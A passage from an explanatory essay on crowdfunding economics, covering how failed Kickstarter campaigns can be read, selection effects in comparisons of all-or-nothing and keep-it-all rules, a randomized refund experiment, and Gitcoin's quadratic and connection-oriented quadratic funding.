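We would expect this pattern if many campaigns ended in failure equilibria. The campaign described earlier needs $10,000 and is worth $50 to each of 400 people. Suppose ten friends of the creator pledge $50 each, bringing it to 5 percent of its goal. Everyone else sees the low total, decides the campaign is doomed and doesn't pledge. No one person can rescue it, and $20,000 in benefits is lost.

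Suppose instead that only the ten friends wanted the project. The campaign again ends with $500 from ten backers, but this time its failure saves everyone money. Or suppose 400 people would have wanted the project, but 390 never heard of it. Kickstarter's records would be the same in all three cases.

Kickstarter also reports that 79 percent of the projects that raised more than 20 percent of their goals went on to succeed. Early pledges may give later backers confidence, but a project that many people want is also more likely to pass 20 percent in the first place. It is equally unclear why so few projects narrowly miss their goals, since keen backers and the creator's family both have a reason to make up a small shortfall.

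In the Purdue laboratory experiment, where every project was worth funding, failed campaigns that offered no bonus still raised an average of 71 percent of their target. On Kickstarter, four out of five failed campaigns raised 20 percent or less. Groups of ten students differ greatly from a crowd of strangers, but the size of the gap suggests that many failed Kickstarter campaigns lacked either an audience or a product that people wanted.

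Better data could help distinguish between the explanations. A platform could count the people who viewed each campaign, then ask a sample of them whether they wanted the project to happen and whether they expected it to reach its goal. If thousands viewed a campaign and many wanted the project but few expected it to succeed, that would look like an assurance problem. If most viewers weren't interested, no change of rules would have helped.

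An experiment would be more convincing. The platform could offer a refund bonus on randomly chosen stalled campaigns and tell backers that the choice was random, so they wouldn't take the offer as a sign of quality. The bonus adds no money toward the goal, so if these campaigns succeeded much more often than the other stalled campaigns, expectations had probably been keeping people from contributing.

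Without such tests, high success rates are hard to interpret. Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* (2025) reports a success rate of close to 80 percent for that year's six "Open Calls", which included Micro Game May, an event for small games. Drawing attention to a group of projects may help backers coordinate, as it did in Ansink's experiments. But more than half of the creators in the Open Calls had run campaigns before, and they might have done well without the added attention.

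### When organisers choose the rule

The same difficulty affects comparisons between all-or-nothing and keep-it-all campaigns on platforms that let the organiser choose. An organiser who is confident of reaching the goal gives up little by promising refunds, while one who expects to fall short has more reason to choose keep-it-all.

Suppose the all-or-nothing rule has no effect on whether a campaign reaches its goal. A platform has 100 strong campaigns, which reach their goals 60 percent of the time, and 100 weak ones, which reach theirs 20 percent of the time. If 80 of the strong campaigns and 30 of the weak ones choose all-or-nothing, 49 percent of the all-or-nothing campaigns reach their goals, compared with 29 percent of the others. The 20-point difference arises entirely because strong campaigns chose all-or-nothing more often.

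Researchers can adjust for the size of the goal or the type of project, but they can't observe how confident the organiser was. Projects also differ in how useful partial funding is. A film that needs $50,000 may be impossible to make with $30,000, while a food bank can use any amount. Organisers of projects like the food bank have good reason to keep partial funding, and missing the goal is not really failure for them.

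The Florida experiment avoids this problem because List and Lucking-Reiley assigned the rule at random. Donors gave 21 percent more when they could get their money back, but the centre kept less because it had to return the cheques from two of the three refund groups. It kept $1,775 from the refund groups, compared with $2,492 from the groups without refunds. When the target was within reach, the refund brought in $290 more. An organiser who can use a partial sum and doubts that the appeal will succeed may therefore do better without offering a refund, at least for a single appeal.

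This calculation leaves out the effects on donors. Those who got their cheques back could spend the money on something else, and they may be more willing to respond to the next fundraising letter.

### Products and public goods

Most of the money on Kickstarter pays for things that backers will own. Games, technology and design account for about 72 percent of the $9.41 billion pledged on the site. The largest campaign so far raised about $46 million in 2025 for a printer made by EufyMake. People who didn't pledge didn't receive a printer, so they had little opportunity to free-ride. The assurance problem remained, because nobody would get a printer through the campaign unless enough people ordered one.

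Other projects combine a private reward with a public good. A backer of a documentary may receive a signed poster, but if the film appears free online, everyone can watch it. Differences in cost, audience and quality seem to affect a project's chance of success at least as much as whether other people can share the result. Free-riding could help explain why journalism has one of the lowest success rates in Kickstarter's published breakdown, at 23.5 percent, compared with 67 percent for comics. But technology projects, which usually promise backers a product, succeed only 23 percent of the time.

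Civic crowdfunding raises money for true public goods, such as parks, from which backers get nothing that their neighbours don't also get. The Jamestown hayfields and the Traverse City windmill are small examples. A high success rate for printers and board games shows that a threshold and a refund can coordinate customers, but it is little evidence that they can persuade people to pay for something they could have for free.

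### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, an online platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, adopted quadratic funding soon after economists proposed the idea. It uses neither a threshold nor a refund. Software foundations, charities and companies provide the subsidy for each funding round, usually between $50,000 and $200,000. The round's managers approve a list of projects, and people then give to the ones they like.

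The fixed subsidy changes how the formula works. Suppose a round has $1,000 to distribute. Ten people give $4 each to one project, and 100 people give $1 each to another. The original formula would award subsidies of $360 and $9,900, far more than the round can afford. Gitcoin scales them down in proportion, so the first project gets $35 and the second $965, unless the round caps what one project can receive. Under the original formula, an extra dollar from one of the ten donors would have added about $9.50 to their project, including the dollar itself. With the scaling, it adds about $1.80, and 80 cents of that comes out of the other project's subsidy.

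Projects therefore compete for donors. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. Six complained that the formula gave too much to the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". Donors had no time to study every project, so they picked names they knew, and a team could gain more from marketing than from improving its software. One manager thought the problem corrected itself, because projects that attracted attention without delivering anything soon lost support.

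Miller and colleagues traced the problem to the formula's assumption that donors are selfish. If people also care about how much others benefit, they give more than they would under that assumption, and the formula overfunds the project. For example, suppose one program is useful to two people and another to only one person, who has many loyal friends. As more of those friends donate, the second program receives almost the whole subsidy, although it benefits fewer people.

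Their alternative, connection-oriented quadratic funding, gives larger subsidies to projects that draw support from different groups. For each pair of groups, the rule adds up each group's gifts, leaving out people who belong to both, then multiplies the two totals and adds the square root of the product to the subsidy. The next table shows the subsidy, before any scaling, when 100 people give $1 each and nobody belongs to more than one group.

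| How the donors divide into groups | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| All in one group | $0 |
| Two groups of 50 | $100 |
| Ten groups of 10 | $900 |
| Each donor separate, as in ordinary quadratic funding | $9,900 |

Gitcoin knows little about its donors, so it groups them by the projects they support. One manager saw a flaw in this, because people who independently conclude that the same few projects are good end up in the same groups, and their support then counts for less.

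Since late 2023, Gitcoin has run 38 rounds and distributed about $4.5 million. Managers could choose the old rule, the new one or a mixture, and they chose the new rule or a mixture in 32 rounds, which distributed about $4 million. All eight interviewees thought the new rule allocated money better. This is good evidence that managers like the rule, but weaker evidence that it funds better projects, because nobody measured what the projects were worth. In simulations with 25 donors, the new rule produced more total benefit than quadratic funding when donors cared about each other. But the simulations had a single project and an unlimited subsidy, so they left out the competition that had caused the complaints.

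The new rule may also make people less eager to take part. One manager said donors had enjoyed knowing that a dollar might bring a project $100 in subsidy, and the prospect of large subsidies had led projects to recruit supporters. Four of the eight managers worried that the new rule weakened these incentives. Two others thought it would increase activity, because donors now had a reason to support several projects rather than only their favourite.
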